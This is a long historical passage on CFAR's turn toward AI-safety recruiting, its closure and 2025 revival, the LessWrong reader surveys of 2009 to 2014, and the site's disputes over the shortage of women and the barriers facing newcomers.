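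CFAR summed up its approach as "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting", meaning it would make people's beliefs more accurate instead of spreading a message. A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it does not. Readers pointed out that a lower score is better, so boosting it would make people less accurate. Another reader thought the new mission statement on CFAR's website had so much jargon that it would put off some of the people it was meant to attract.

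Other objections were more serious. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May had been willing to go partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose work on AI they doubted. A donor who had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes now refused to give it "even 1 cent", but offered to give more than before to a neutral successor.

The lawyer from the early camp made the fullest case for neutrality. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who worried about AI, they would be tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported this worry, and would miss what people with other interests might have taught them. The lawyer accepted that rationality training could help awkward young engineers make friends and become 10 to 20 percent more productive, but had hoped it would produce tycoons, mayors and Olympians. Five years later,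 the lawyer instead saw some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes.

Defenders replied that the "couple of research institutes" had achieved a lot. The leaders of the Future of Life Institute had attended CFAR, the institute's volunteers included people CFAR had inspired, and its conference had led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million for AI safety. Others argued that people can plan together more easily when they know that everyone around them is committed to AI safety. This is a good reason to have an organisation for AI safety, but critics had already suggested founding a separate one and leaving CFAR neutral.

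In a footnote to her follow-up post, Salamon wrote that she had "goofed this up historically", most notably with Smith and Galef, who had joined to build a neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning rather than deceit. At the end of the year Galef stepped down as president and started a project to help decision-makers, and Salamon took her place.

The Institute had been open about its motive at the 2011 mini-camp, so CFAR was in some ways returning to its original purpose. CFAR reported in 2025 that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who mostly gave because it recruited for MIRI or helped with AI safety in other ways.

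### Closure and return

In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI also began running five-day workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, and they held eight in the first year. Salamon later described these as partly a recruiting aid for MIRI. MIRI kept much of its research private, so she wanted participants to judge it by how well its people seemed to think. To impress the participants, who had come to practise honest reasoning, she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often kept quiet about her views when they might sound foolish.

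CFAR was soon in trouble. In September 2018 it disbanded a volunteer council that had badly mishandled allegations of sexual harassment against a member of the community. CFAR cancelled that year's fundraiser and was short of money by spring 2019. Open Philanthropy made its final grant to CFAR in February 2020. When the pandemic ended large gatherings, the staff took a sabbatical. By then CFAR had run about sixty retreats. Its programmes had about 1,900 attendances, counting repeat visits.

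CFAR (2025) dates its active period to 2012–2020 and says it was quiet until mid-2025, though it ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022. In her retrospective that year, Salamon judged that CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards a real art of rationality. In the comments, she listed among its achievements several useful techniques and the many people who were glad to have met through the workshops.

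CFAR held a new pilot workshop in California in November 2025 and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About two-thirds of the material was old. The fee ranged from $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. The teachers now worked part time, and CFAR no longer aimed to recruit people for AI safety. Salamon wrote that in the past she had been constantly frightened about AI, and had paid most attention to guests who might do AI safety research, donate or organise other alumni. She now wanted staff and guests to learn equally from each other.

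Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who left in 2019, publicly advised people not to go. He believed that more than 95% of past participants had come to no harm, but that some staff had occasionally put their own undisclosed aims ahead of a participant's interests. He did not trust them to have changed. He would not give details, and a reader complained that nobody could judge or answer such a general charge. But Salamon's own account of the old workshops supports part of the charge, and she mentioned his warning when she asked for donations that December.

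She was asking because CFAR had only enough money for about four months. The November workshop had lost about $28,400, and CFAR expected to lose more on the four workshops it hoped to run in 2026. Salamon wrote that if CFAR could not support itself without its old appeal to AI donors, she would close it rather than return to that appeal. In June 2026 CFAR announced its next workshop, in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October.

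## Who came, according to the reader surveys of 2009 to 2014

Nobody kept a list of the people who came in through the blogs, meetups, camps and the Harry Potter story. The closest substitute is a series of surveys of LessWrong's readers. Scott Alexander, who wrote on the site as Yvain, ran the first in the spring of 2009, a few months after the site opened, and then one a year from 2011 to 2014. Readers filled in an online form about their age, work, beliefs and habits, and Alexander published the results along with most of the raw answers.

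The surveys' sizes are hard to compare because they stayed open for different lengths of time. The 2012 survey ran for 23 days, and 1,195 people answered it. The 2013 survey ran for 40 days, but 1,506 people answered in its first 23, so participation did grow. The 2014 survey ran for 27 days, which may fully explain the small drop that year.

Anyone who saw the form could answer, and nobody verified the answers. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander threw out an answer from someone who claimed to spend 40,579 minutes a day on LessWrong, though a day has only 1,440.

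### Young men with computers

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Women | 3% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| White | 94% | 87% | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| United States | – | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | – | 60% | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| Students | – | 43% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
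| Computing, including AI | – | 38% | 38% | 40% | 42% |
| Atheist | 85% | 83% | 83% | 79% | 80% |
| Liberal | 38% | 34% | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| Libertarian | 45% | 32% | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| Socialist or social democrat | 12% | 27% | 28% | 31% | 39% |
| Unfriendly AI the likeliest catastrophe | – | 17% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Median guess for the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 | – | 2089 | 2090 |

A dash means Alexander reported no figure. The 2009 percentages on race, religion and politics, from *survey results*, leave out people who skipped the question or gave an unreadable answer. Later percentages generally include them.

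The average age barely changed in five years, so new readers must have been younger than the ones already there. Many were still studying, which suited a visiting fellowship that paid no salary. The Institute most wanted mathematicians, and from 2012 to 2014 between 109 and 139 respondents a year gave mathematics as their field, compared with only 39 to 47 who gave AI.

About four in five respondents were atheists, though around 60% of 2013 respondents came from at least mildly religious families. Mike Blume, who lost his faith while reading Yudkowsky's essays, had a fairly typical background.

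The libertarian share fell by almost half. One reader who analysed the 2011 answers found that people who had been around longest were the most likely to be libertarians, and suggested that they had come from Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog. The share of social democrats jumped in 2014 mostly because Alexander had changed the label from "Socialist" to "Social Democratic" without changing its description, which drew about eight percentage points from the liberal share.

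### How many cared about AI

From 2011, Alexander also reported which disaster respondents feared most. In 2012 he asked which was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first every time. One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences and only 16.5% chose unfriendly AI. Another replied that if 83.5% had chosen it, people would have taken that as proof of groupthink.

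The question is a poor measure of concern because each person could pick only one disaster. Someone who gave an engineered pandemic a 6% chance and AI a 5% chance would have picked the pandemic. In 2014 Alexander asked readers more directly what they thought of MIRI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its mission 3.9 on average and its effectiveness 3.2.

Readers' donations were very uneven. The 1,191 people who reported in 2013 how much they had given to MIRI or CFAR averaged $307 each, or about $366,000 in total, but at least three quarters of them had given nothing. Respondents who called themselves effective altruists gave $800 on average and everyone else gave $53, so effective altruists supplied nearly nine tenths of the money despite being only about a third of those who answered. The Institute had been spending about $500,000 a year in 2011, so if the answers are honest, a small part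 of LessWrong's readership was an important source of money for it. A few large donors could account for most of the total, and some may have supported the Institute before LessWrong existed.

### How they found the site

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader since Overcoming Bias | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |
| Link from another site | 24% | 24% | 23% | 31% |
| HPMOR | 18% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
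| Friend | 11% | 12% | 15% | 13% |
| Search engine | 9% | – | 9% | 8% |

In 2013, 400 people, almost a quarter of respondents, said that HPMOR had brought them. The story's share rose partly because the number of Overcoming Bias veterans, a group newcomers could not join, was shrinking. Excluding the veterans, HPMOR brought in 25% of respondents in 2011, 28% in 2012, and 30% in both 2013 and 2014. Its pull on newcomers was already strong in 2011 and seems to have levelled off before Yudkowsky finished the story.

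Individual blogs each sent far fewer readers than the largest sources. Muehlhauser's blog, Common Sense Atheism, sent 18 people in 2011 and 33 in 2013, more than any other site named in those years. Alexander's new blog, Slate Star Codex, overtook it in 2014 with 40. Scott Aaronson's blog sent four or five people in each year it was listed. Bloggingheads, where Yudkowsky had debated many people, is not on the 2013 list of sites that sent more than one reader, though people who found his writing through an early video there would probably have counted themselves as Overcoming Bias readers. One person came through a school course in 2011, and one in 2013.

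The question allowed only one answer, but people often came through more than one source. Thirteen people named TV Tropes in 2013, and some of them may have found HPMOR there first. The story also mattered to readers who had come some other way. In 2012, 659 respondents had read all the chapters so far, more than twice as many as had read nearly all of the Sequences. Ninety-nine had never heard of the Sequences.

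### Women, men and HPMOR

The 2011 answers show how much a channel could affect who came. That year 92 women and 972 men took part. A reader who split the data by sex found that 33% of the women and 17% of the men had come through HPMOR. If everyone answered the question, that makes:

- 0.33 × 92 ≈ 30 women
- 0.17 × 972 ≈ 165 men

Women were about 15% of the people HPMOR brought in, but under 9% of respondents overall. If women had come through the story at the same rate as men, it would have brought in about 16 women instead of 30.

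Overcoming Bias had the opposite pattern, accounting for 18% of the women and 29% of the men. That is about 17 women and 282 men, so women were under 6% of this group.

The assumption that everyone answered seems safe enough, since the estimates add up to 195 people for HPMOR and 299 for Overcoming Bias, close to Alexander's own totals of 196 and 302. The gap in women's share was smaller the following year, when women were 14% of HPMOR's arrivals and 10% of all respondents. Friends also brought in a larger share of the women than of the men in 2011, 18% against 10%. Still, about 85% of the people who came through the story that year were men, so it could only slightly ease the shortage of women, which had dismayed at least one female reader in 2009.

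### The argument about IQ

The average IQ annoyed people more than any other result. IQ tests are scaled so that the average person scores 100 and about one in fifty reaches 130. In 2009 the respondents who gave a score reported an average of 146. A commenter worked out that even the median, 141.5, would put the typical reader in the top 0.3% of the population, and wrote, "I don't think any public blog is that elite." The reported average fell to 140 in 2011, 139 in 2012 and 138 in 2013 and 2014.

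Alexander defended the figures with other evidence. In 2012 he asked respondents for their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and the average converted to an IQ of about 144. Respondents averaged only 126 on a free online test, but he trusted that measure least. In 2013 the 101 people who had taken a respectable test after the age of 15 averaged 139. He concluded that the numbers "should be presumed accurate".

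Critics had already pointed out that only 382 of the 1,195 respondents in 2012 reported an IQ, and that people may be more willing to share a high one. One reader calculated that if everybody else averaged 100, the true average would be 112. That assumption is very pessimistic, since the others were also mostly well educated, and another reader noted that 74% of respondents had answered at least one of the questions about test scores. One critic also objected that Alexander had used an SAT conversion chart some twenty years out of date.

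In 2024 Alexander lowered his guess for LessWrong's average IQ to 128. *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* draws on a different survey, by the website ClearerThinking, in which 3,700 people took reasoning tests and reported old scores. Those who remembered an IQ score reported an average of 131, but their results on the new tests corresponded to an IQ of 114. People who remembered their SAT scores also did better on the tests than the group as a whole. Alexander now thought that even official IQ tests were unreliable above about 135, and that his earlier conversion from SAT scores to IQ had been too generous.

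*The average rationalist IQ is about 122*, posted that December, gives a lower estimate. The median SAT score in 2014 was 2.42 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is 15 IQ points). Because SAT scores and IQ correlate at only about 0.8, the writer multiplied 2.42 by 0.8 to get an IQ of 129, then subtracted 6 points because people with good scores are more likely to remember them, which left 123. Commenters objected to the multiplication. It is right if SAT scores are all one knows about a group, but LessWrong never selected its readers by SAT score. If it attracted people for a general ability that raises both scores equally, the 2.42 should not be reduced, and the estimate is about 130 after the same 6-point subtraction.

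An average IQ in the 120s is plausible for a site full of students and programmers who enjoy long essays on probability, but it is not very informative about recruitment, because the Institute was looking for a handful of people at the level of olympiad winners. As one reader noted, ordinary tests can hardly distinguish one person in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

The Institute also wanted sound judgement, which Alexander tried to test. In 2012 he asked when Thomas Bayes was born and how sure people were that their answer was within 20 years. Those who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time. Respondents also did badly the next year on a question about Europe's population, even if they had read most of the Sequences. Results were better in 2014, when there were ten questions. People expected to get 4.8 right on average and got 4.4. Those who had attended a full CFAR workshop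 were less overconfident than the average respondent, but so were those with the highest test scores, so the workshop may not have been the cause.

### Who the surveys missed

Hardly any of these readers were AI safety researchers, and a channel that brought in many readers may have brought in few researchers. If, for example, one in 200 of the 400 people who cited HPMOR in 2013 became researchers, and one in 20 of the 241 who cited a friend, then HPMOR would have brought in 2 researchers and friends would have brought in 12. The surveys are consistent with this and with the reverse.

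Frequent visitors were also much more likely to answer. Somebody who opened LessWrong every day was certain to visit while the 2012 survey was open, while somebody who visited once every three months had about a one in four chance of doing so. The site had far more visitors than respondents. According to *lesswrong analytics february 2009 to january 2017*, it recorded 19.7 million visits in that period, or more than 200,000 a month. Traffic began a general decline in early 2012, but the number of respondents kept growing until 2013, so the respondent count is a poor guide to the number of readers.

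The surveys also missed some of the most committed people. Alexander knew members who had never heard of the survey because they spent their time in the chat room or only went to meetups. In 2012 about 1,390 accounts had written at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. More than half of the active commenters had therefore left or not taken part.

Departures can distort the referral figures even if everyone who remains answers honestly. A story and a search engine might each bring in 100 people a year, with 80% of the story's recruits staying from one year to the next but only 40% of the search engine's. The number still present would eventually settle at 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 for the story and 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167 for the search engine. About three times as many people in a survey would then name the story, although both sources attracted people at the same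 rate. HPMOR may have had this advantage, since readers waiting for the next chapter had a reason to come back. People who looked at LessWrong once, disliked it and never returned are missing from all five surveys.

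## The shortage of women and the arguments about it, 2009 to 2014

In July 2009, during a long dispute about how men on LessWrong talked about women, a 20-year-old woman explained that she was a great advocate of the site but rarely felt she had anything to offer it, and that offhand remarks about women there often upset her. She had been reading for over a year, evidently starting with Overcoming Bias, but was missing from the 2009 survey. The Singularity Institute was recruiting through LessWrong, so whatever kept women away could also deprive it of researchers and donors.

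### What Alicorn asked for

The dispute began on 19 July, when a member posting as Alicorn asked the others for help. She believed she was the most active woman on the site. She wrote that she was hard to offend and that feminism was not her main interest, so something was wrong if men there offended her without trying.

She wanted fewer comments that treated women as objects rather than as people who make their own decisions, and fewer sweeping claims about women without strong data. She also objected to the admiration for pickup artists, men who study and teach ways to seduce women. If members had to praise one, she wanted them to choose somebody whose methods did not depersonalise women, and to say so. She had some supporters, but they usually spoke up only after she did, and other readers still voted for the comments she disliked.

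Some of these comments treated "getting" attractive women as a sign of a man's success. A 21-year-old woman, commenting for the first time, wrote that this put her in the same category as "a fancy car or a big house". She and her friends found such talk so off-putting that she kept reading only for Yudkowsky's writing.

Other women disagreed with Alicorn. One said she did not care about social pressure on women and thought people who got upset about it were laughable. Another, who was working through the Institute's reading list on AI, thought some of the men were careless but doubted that sexism explained the shortage. She had tried hard to interest her boyfriend in the site, but he refused because he found some of the discussions ridiculous.

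Several men objected mainly to Alicorn's approach. She had begun by warning that her post would not interest people who dismissed women's complaints as whining, and one reader took this to mean that she would call anyone who disagreed a sexist. Another said that he would gladly have changed his wording as a favour, but that she had made it a question of ethics, so everyone had to take sides.

A commenter, evidently Robin Hanson, argued that hardly anyone has overwhelming data about men and women, so demanding it would end the discussion. He added that Alicorn was generalising about LessWrong without such data herself. One reader answered that she had linked to many examples. Another thought she was asking people to be less certain of a small study when it confirms what they already believe, not to stop discussing the subject.

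### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky replied within days. He suspected that being left out hurt more than being treated as an object. A man who tells his readers that they will "still find women alluring", for example, has forgotten that some of them are women. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imagined story about Frank, whose twin brother is about to be framed for murder. To give his brother an alibi, Frank tricks a cab driver into waiting outside a flat, then tries to persuade any woman in a bar to go home with him. Frank uses her as a tool, but Yudkowsky thought female readers would not mind, because Frank uses everyone that way and the author is clearly writing for women too.

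A bisexual woman partly agreed. She would have liked more women to be interested in her, so advice on attracting them might have been useful, but pickup writing felt to her like instructions for somebody else on how to hack her brain. Another reader pointed out that Frank is imaginary and his situation very rare. Readers would have good reason to worry, this reader said, if a real Frank came to LessWrong to teach people how to trick cab drivers and women. These replies suggest that the problem was manipulation as well as exclusion.

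Yudkowsky proposed that members avoid language that made either sex feel unwelcome. If a woman said that a comment had made her feel excluded, its writer should not try to prove her wrong, because the comment had in fact had that effect on her. A man who could not see the problem should accept the edits people suggested. Yudkowsky thought that votes were enough to punish a bad comment and that arguments about gender politics belonged elsewhere. He also wanted members to stop discussing pickup artistry, since it was driving women away.

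But he refused to worry about hypothetical offence. If he offended a female rationalist, he wrote, she could tell him. This spared writers from endlessly guessing what might offend, but it relied on offended readers to complain, and the 21-year-old had kept quiet until Alicorn spoke.

### The cost of dropping a subject

Many members wanted to keep discussing pickup because they considered it a practical use of evolutionary psychology and valued LessWrong for having so few forbidden topics. One man had studied the pickup scene closely and had criticised parts of it on the site as unethical. He compared banning the topic to ending crime by setting up a police state. He noted that few people had replied to his careful posts while crude ones produced long threads, so readers who remembered only the long threads had a distorted picture of the discussion.

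A woman made perhaps the best argument for keeping pickup artistry as a subject of discussion. Pickup artists teach the "neg", a slightly insulting remark meant to make a woman less sure of herself. She reasoned that a woman who knows about negs can decide either to enjoy them or to avoid men who use them, and is better off either way than a woman who has never heard of them. Learning about pickup had also shown her that she had not always known why she made her decisions.

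Others were more concerned about LessWrong's reputation. One member credited much of Overcoming Bias's success to its link with Hanson and Oxford, and feared that LessWrong would look like a club for "underachieving sex-starved male computer programmers". He suggested avoiding anything that would keep away a thinker like Richard Dawkins or Daniel Dennett. A critic called this cowardly and compared it to dropping Copernicus so that Jesuits would feel comfortable. The reply was that the Church took Galileo seriously because of his high status, and that members could discuss any idea if they presented it decently.

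The reply is convincing about wording, since nobody gave an example of a useful claim about attraction that required talking about "getting" women. But the reply does not justify dropping the whole subject, and members did not drop it. By October 2010 they were linking to *More art, less stink*, a post on how to take the unpleasantness out of pickup, and in February 2011 someone proposed another post on seduction for heterosexual men.

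One member feared the quarrel more than either outcome. He wrote that a 95% male community that learned to think well was worth more to the world than an 80% male one crippled by a feud. He planned to delete his account and return under a new name so that nobody would know which side he had been on, and he recommended that Alicorn do the same. She declined because she stood by what she wrote and wanted to keep the reputation she had built. Another reader asked why they could not have an 80% male community that thought well and solved this problem too. The feud never grew as large as the first member feared, though one participant found that somebody had voted down about 80 of his unrelated comments.

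### Tone, topics and the supply of women

Nobody in the dispute knew how many women the talk had driven away. Yudkowsky had discussed other causes that April in *Of Gender and Rationality*. He listed nine possible explanations for the shortage, including that LessWrong was too argumentative, that male writers attract male readers, that girls learn to think of logic as unfeminine, that teenage boys are more willing to try strange ideas, and that women were reading but not commenting. He had noticed that the gender balance was better at meetups than among active commenters. He wanted to create rationalists, not female rationalists in particular, but he did not want to lose half the potential ones for a silly reason.

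One man argued in July that the subject matter caused the shortage of women. He wrote that the site was far less sexist than society at large, and that a blog by an openly misogynistic pickup artist had a larger share of female commenters. Few people of either sex, he argued, wanted to read about Newcomb's problem (a puzzle in decision theory) or human-level AI, and most of those who did were men. But women went to the pickup blog because they were interested in dating, so their presence there is weak evidence of how many women interested in AI would put up with similar talk.

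Men's impressions of the site were also weak evidence. LWN's *OSCON keynote* (2009), a news item about a speech that same month on women in open-source software, reports a survey of people who wrote such software, in which 80% of the women had noticed sexism in their community and 80% of the men never had. A commenter thought this was almost true by definition, since people notice mistreatment of their own group more. If so, a man who has noticed no sexism should not conclude that there is none.

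The best available check is to compare LessWrong with the fields its readers came from. Kuhn's *On inclusivity in Less Wrong* quotes Scott Alexander's estimate that computer science was about 80% male, and mathematics and physics 80 to 90%. The site's 2012 and 2013 surveys found about one woman for every nine men. If all its readers had come from computer science, with one woman for every four men, women would have joined at about 44% of the men's rate. If they had all come from a field that was 90% male, women and men would have joined at about the same rate.

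Only about 40% of respondents worked in computing, and many of the others came from fields with more women. The supply of women in these fields therefore explains much of the shortage, but probably not all of it. The comparison does not show how much of the rest arose because women were not interested and how much because interested women left.

### Ideas for bringing women in

In the April discussion, a commenter who was evidently Anna Salamon opposed recruiting women as an end in itself. She had attended several programmes for women in mathematics as a student and found them all lousy. She thought organisers usually attracted more women by watering down whatever made a programme distinctive. She preferred adding subjects that would improve the site and also happened to interest many women, such as how to understand one's own motives. About a year later, Alicorn wrote posts of this kind.

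Salamon also suggested teaching "gateway" skills. She had read about a chemistry course in which women did worse than men until the teachers added a lesson on mentally rotating objects, after which the scores evened out. She could not find the source and warned readers not to rely on the story. On LessWrong, the missing skill might be staying cheerful under criticism. One woman recalled that a boss's correction used to make her afraid and ashamed, while her male colleagues just fixed the mistake. A book on business culture had helped her see this. She did not think women had to do all the adapting, though, since people on LessWrong were supposed to be trying to change.

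Later, the Dutch LessWrong group tried Salamon's approach by finding a partner community with different strengths. Its members went to weekly "ecstatic dance" parties with people interested in spirituality, and some signed up for Zen retreats. They hoped to learn something about rationality. The spiritual crowd's gender ratio was also roughly the reverse of LessWrong's, with more women than men.

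In 2011 the Institute specifically encouraged women to apply for its rationality mini-camp. But plans to attract women could annoy them. In the July 2009 dispute, the 20-year-old reader told the men to imagine a LessWrong run by women who had noticed that men like hunting and planned to use it to attract more of them. Men who did not care for hunting, the reader said, would want to explain that not all men liked it. A commenter who had run a gender-balanced IT department replied that men often discussed how to bring in more women without asking any women.

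### Unwelcome behaviour at meetups

At meetups, a woman could also face unwanted touching or a man who would not leave her alone. In September 2012, *How to deal with someone in a LessWrong meeting being creepy* pointed readers to advice that science-fiction fans had written about the same problem. According to one reader's summary, the worst damage often comes after the incident, when the woman complains, the man's friends say he meant no harm, and everybody worries about his feelings. He carries on, and she either puts up with it or leaves the group.

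Readers found it hard to write a rule for complaints. If a man has to change only when many people object, he can go on bothering one isolated newcomer, who probably needs the most help, but if he has to change whenever anyone objects, one unreasonable person can control the group. One reader therefore suggested rules about particular acts, under which members would stop asking for something once told to stop, and would not hug or touch anyone who had not already done the same to them.

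Some men thought asking permission for a hug would make them look insecure, at least where people normally hint. Others replied that hinting is cruel to people who are bad at reading hints, and that a meetup of a dozen people could agree to ask openly. Another objection was that the advice resembled drug regulation, preventing every possible bad event while greatly burdening everyone else. This is a reasonable worry about vague rules against being creepy, which an anxious man might obey by talking to no one. The rule about hugs is only a small burden, because anyone who wants a hug can still ask for one.

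### The LW Women series

In the same discussion, a woman wrote that she often wanted to describe her own experiences but did not want to speak for all women. She noted that the latest survey had found fewer than 100 women, so she alone was more than 1% of them. This led to LW Women, an anonymous collection that Daenerys, the organiser of the Columbus group, edited and published in late 2012 and 2013. Daenerys explained that the men tended to drown out the women, who might not bother to post if it felt like a struggle.

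She asked for eight promises before going ahead, and seven women eventually sent her about 18 pages. She told them not to hold back out of politeness. Seven volunteers cannot represent all the women on the site, and women with bad experiences probably had more reason to write.

The first instalment was about growing up as a clever, geeky girl. One contributor had loved *Star Wars* at school, where a boy complained that her characters in their games were always girls. Years later, her partner suggested her to a man who couldn't find anyone to play the card game Magic with, and the man assumed it was a joke. Another contributor had taken up medieval combat at college. The men taught her well, but the only armour they could lend her was too big and left her with a scar. Once she and other women had their own equipment, the group began to keep armour in both sizes.

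The post drew more than 1,200 comments. One man thanked the women because he had known nothing about such experiences until he read accounts like these and began asking women he knew. Another thought most of the stories could have come from his own childhood and were really about being a geek. A third feared that dwelling on small slights would make women more sensitive to them and more resentful, without making the slights any rarer. The father of a baby girl asked how to avoid the usual mistakes, and another father recommended a dinosaur book featuring female scientists. Most members were men, so most of the comments probably came from men too, an imbalance Daenerys had hoped to correct.

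In a later instalment, a contributor described rape and violence by a former partner, and argued that pickup writing belonged to a wider habit of finding excuses for men who hurt women. One reader said he was trying to revise his estimate of how many women in the community had suffered serious abuse. Another was angry because he thought the writer treated women as helpless victims who were not responsible for anything they did.

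In the entry about meetups, a man asked a young woman, "So, do you actually read Less Wrong, or did someone drag you here?" The contributor, sitting nearby, asked whether he had said this because of the woman's heels and lipstick. He said no, but added that most of the women who came to meetups came with someone else. The young woman was a keen reader and told him she was not offended. The contributor pointed out that he could have tested his theory by asking how long she had been reading or which posts she liked best. In an update, the contributor wrote that it had been an honest mistake and that she should have responded more charitably.

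Other women gave milder accounts when answering readers' questions for the project. One said she had never felt uneasy in that way at a LessWrong event. She had once thought a man there was cold and dismissive, until a friend explained that he was shy, which she had not considered because he was handsome and well dressed. Another admitted that she had disliked it when a man sat right beside her at a party, but was pleased when a more attractive man later did almost the same thing.

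Admissions like this made some men doubt they could follow any general advice. In the discussion of *LW Women Entries Creepiness*, a commenter complained that the warnings made bad behaviour seem more common than it was and addressed everyone instead of the few men responsible. He wanted someone to tell those men exactly what they were doing wrong and what to do instead. This would help the men more than a general warning, but it would require somebody at each meetup willing to confront them.

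### What changed

The arguments did bring a few women into the conversation. Besides the 21-year-old, a long-time reader later opened an account because of Alicorn's post. Members' wording was still drawing complaints in May 2013, when a reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Of Gender and Rationality* asked for more neutral examples. This reader thought the existing ones suggested that the writers saw men as intellectual equals and women as things to look at and have sex with.

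Women's share of survey respondents rose from 3% to 12% between 2009 and 2014, though the 3% was only about five women. HPMOR explains only part of the rise, since women would still have been about 7% of respondents in 2011 without the people who came through the story. Better manners may also have helped, but the surveys cannot show how much, because the wording, the readership and the ways people found the site all changed at the same time.

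Ben Kuhn had asked people whether they found LessWrong exclusionary and heard that they did. He thought the site was getting better, but he was less hopeful about the meetups, some of which he called "pretty dire", and he took it as a bad sign that women on the Bay Area mailing list wanted their own group.

In his 2013 survey, Alexander also asked readers to rate feminism and the social justice movement from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Women averaged 4.40 for feminism and 4.21 for social justice, while men averaged 3.75 and 3.55. Alexander compared the feminism scores with a 2007 study in which American women rated feminism 52.5 out of 100, or about 3.1 on his scale. The two surveys used different scales and reached different kinds of people, but the LessWrong men's average was far enough above the American women's that most of these men are unlikely to have been hostile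 to feminism.

One reader replied that people do not always comment in the spirit of their survey answers. Alexander checked whether those who approved of feminism just posted less, and found almost no difference in average approval between people who had posted something (3.80) and people who only read (3.84). Members who had written articles for the site's main section, which newcomers were especially likely to see, averaged 3.47.

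## What else put newcomers off, 2009 to 2014

Men had reasons to stay away too. Some thought that the Institute wanted only geniuses, and others thought that it looked like a cult.

### Only the cool kids

Yudkowsky's old advertisement for seed AI programmers was still annoying people in December 2009, when Salamon urged hesitant readers to apply as visiting fellows. One reader thought their hesitation was understandable, since the advertisement "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'". The reader guessed that Yudkowsky was always meeting people who thought Friendly AI was easy and had written the advertisement with them in mind.

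An intimidating advertisement filters people by confidence more than by ability. Someone who thinks the problem is easy will probably apply anyway, while a careful person may decide not to. The organisers of the 2011 mini-camp saw signs of this and told applicants that many of their most valuable people had hesitated to apply.

Salamon tried to make up for the tone. Under her 2009 call, an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills would be useful to the Institute in a few years. The teenager read quickly and remembered a lot, but rarely understood the mathematics. Salamon asked for an email, because her advice would depend on the person's strengths and situation. Her next call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, was less tactful. She told readers not to be intimidated, but in the same sentence said that most of the smartest people she had ever met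 were at the Institute.

### A long reading list and a private language

In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that an intelligent person who read LessWrong from start to finish would see why the existing projects to build general AI were misguided. He therefore considered his explanatory work in that area "pretty much done". Reading the whole site was a lot to ask of a newcomer. The sceptics who write the website RationalWiki complain on its page *LessWrong* that the Sequences are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*. They recommend reading the researchers Yudkowsky drew on instead, such as Daniel Kahneman. They also suspect that people who struggle through all the essays overrate them to justify the effort.

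The same critics admit that the best essays are clear and useful, but they object to new names for old ideas. Philosophers call the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world "compatibilism", while LessWrong's members called it "requiredism". Philosophers had to learn the new word to join the discussion, and readers who knew only that word would have trouble finding philosophers' work on the idea. Some of the jargon was more helpful because it named things that had no common name, such as an "ugh field", the instinctive distaste people feel for a difficult decision.

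Other readers had come for a different subject. One, who had followed LessWrong for about a month, was mainly interested in Friendly AI and asked whether there was an online community just for that. The camps required less reading, with organisers asking for twenty posts from the core Sequences in 2011 and fifteen in 2012.

### Money, notice and silence

People who could not take an unpaid fellowship might still have managed the 2011 mini-camp, which lasted only a week, but the Institute announced it little more than a month ahead. One reader who could not come on such short notice thought older people would often have this problem, and suggested six months' notice. Another would have had to buy a last-minute ticket from a different continent. Salamon explained that the free week at the rented house had come up unexpectedly, and agreed that many of the people she most wanted needed to plan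 ahead.

Most participants also had to pay for their own travel. The outsider who had reviewed the Institute's tax filings was older than most applicants, had no degree and expected to be rejected. The reviewer donated $275 to cover someone else's flight, and was then accepted too. In 2012 the Institute began charging $650 for a three-day camp and $1,500 for the eight-day one. It offered some scholarships, but one reader calculated that the fee and flight together would cost two months' salary.

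Some applicants heard nothing. A member who signed as Psy-Kosh had applied for the longer 2011 boot camp within a day of the announcement and was still waiting for a reply. Psy-Kosh had also applied for a fellowship earlier, and it took several months and some pestering to get a refusal. Salamon had asked hesitant people to apply and let the Institute decide whether to turn them down, but it had not always sent refusals. She apologised, and later announced that nearly everyone who had applied to the mini-camp should have an answer.

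### The look of a cult

A young reader wanted to attend the mini-camp but first had to describe it to their parents "without it sounding like a cult". Someone suggested calling it a summer programme at an AI think-tank, which the reader liked. Another member had told their parents it was a cult, and explained further when the parents stared.

The next year, the organisers opened their advertisement, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, with a past participant's recommendation to anyone "looking for superpowers". A reader who planned to apply warned them that outsiders would think of a "multilevel marketing seminar" or a "Christian retreat", and asked for a cost breakdown, a sample exercise and a provisional programme. Another reader thought the advertisement, with its testimonials, sounded like an ordinary self-help scam.

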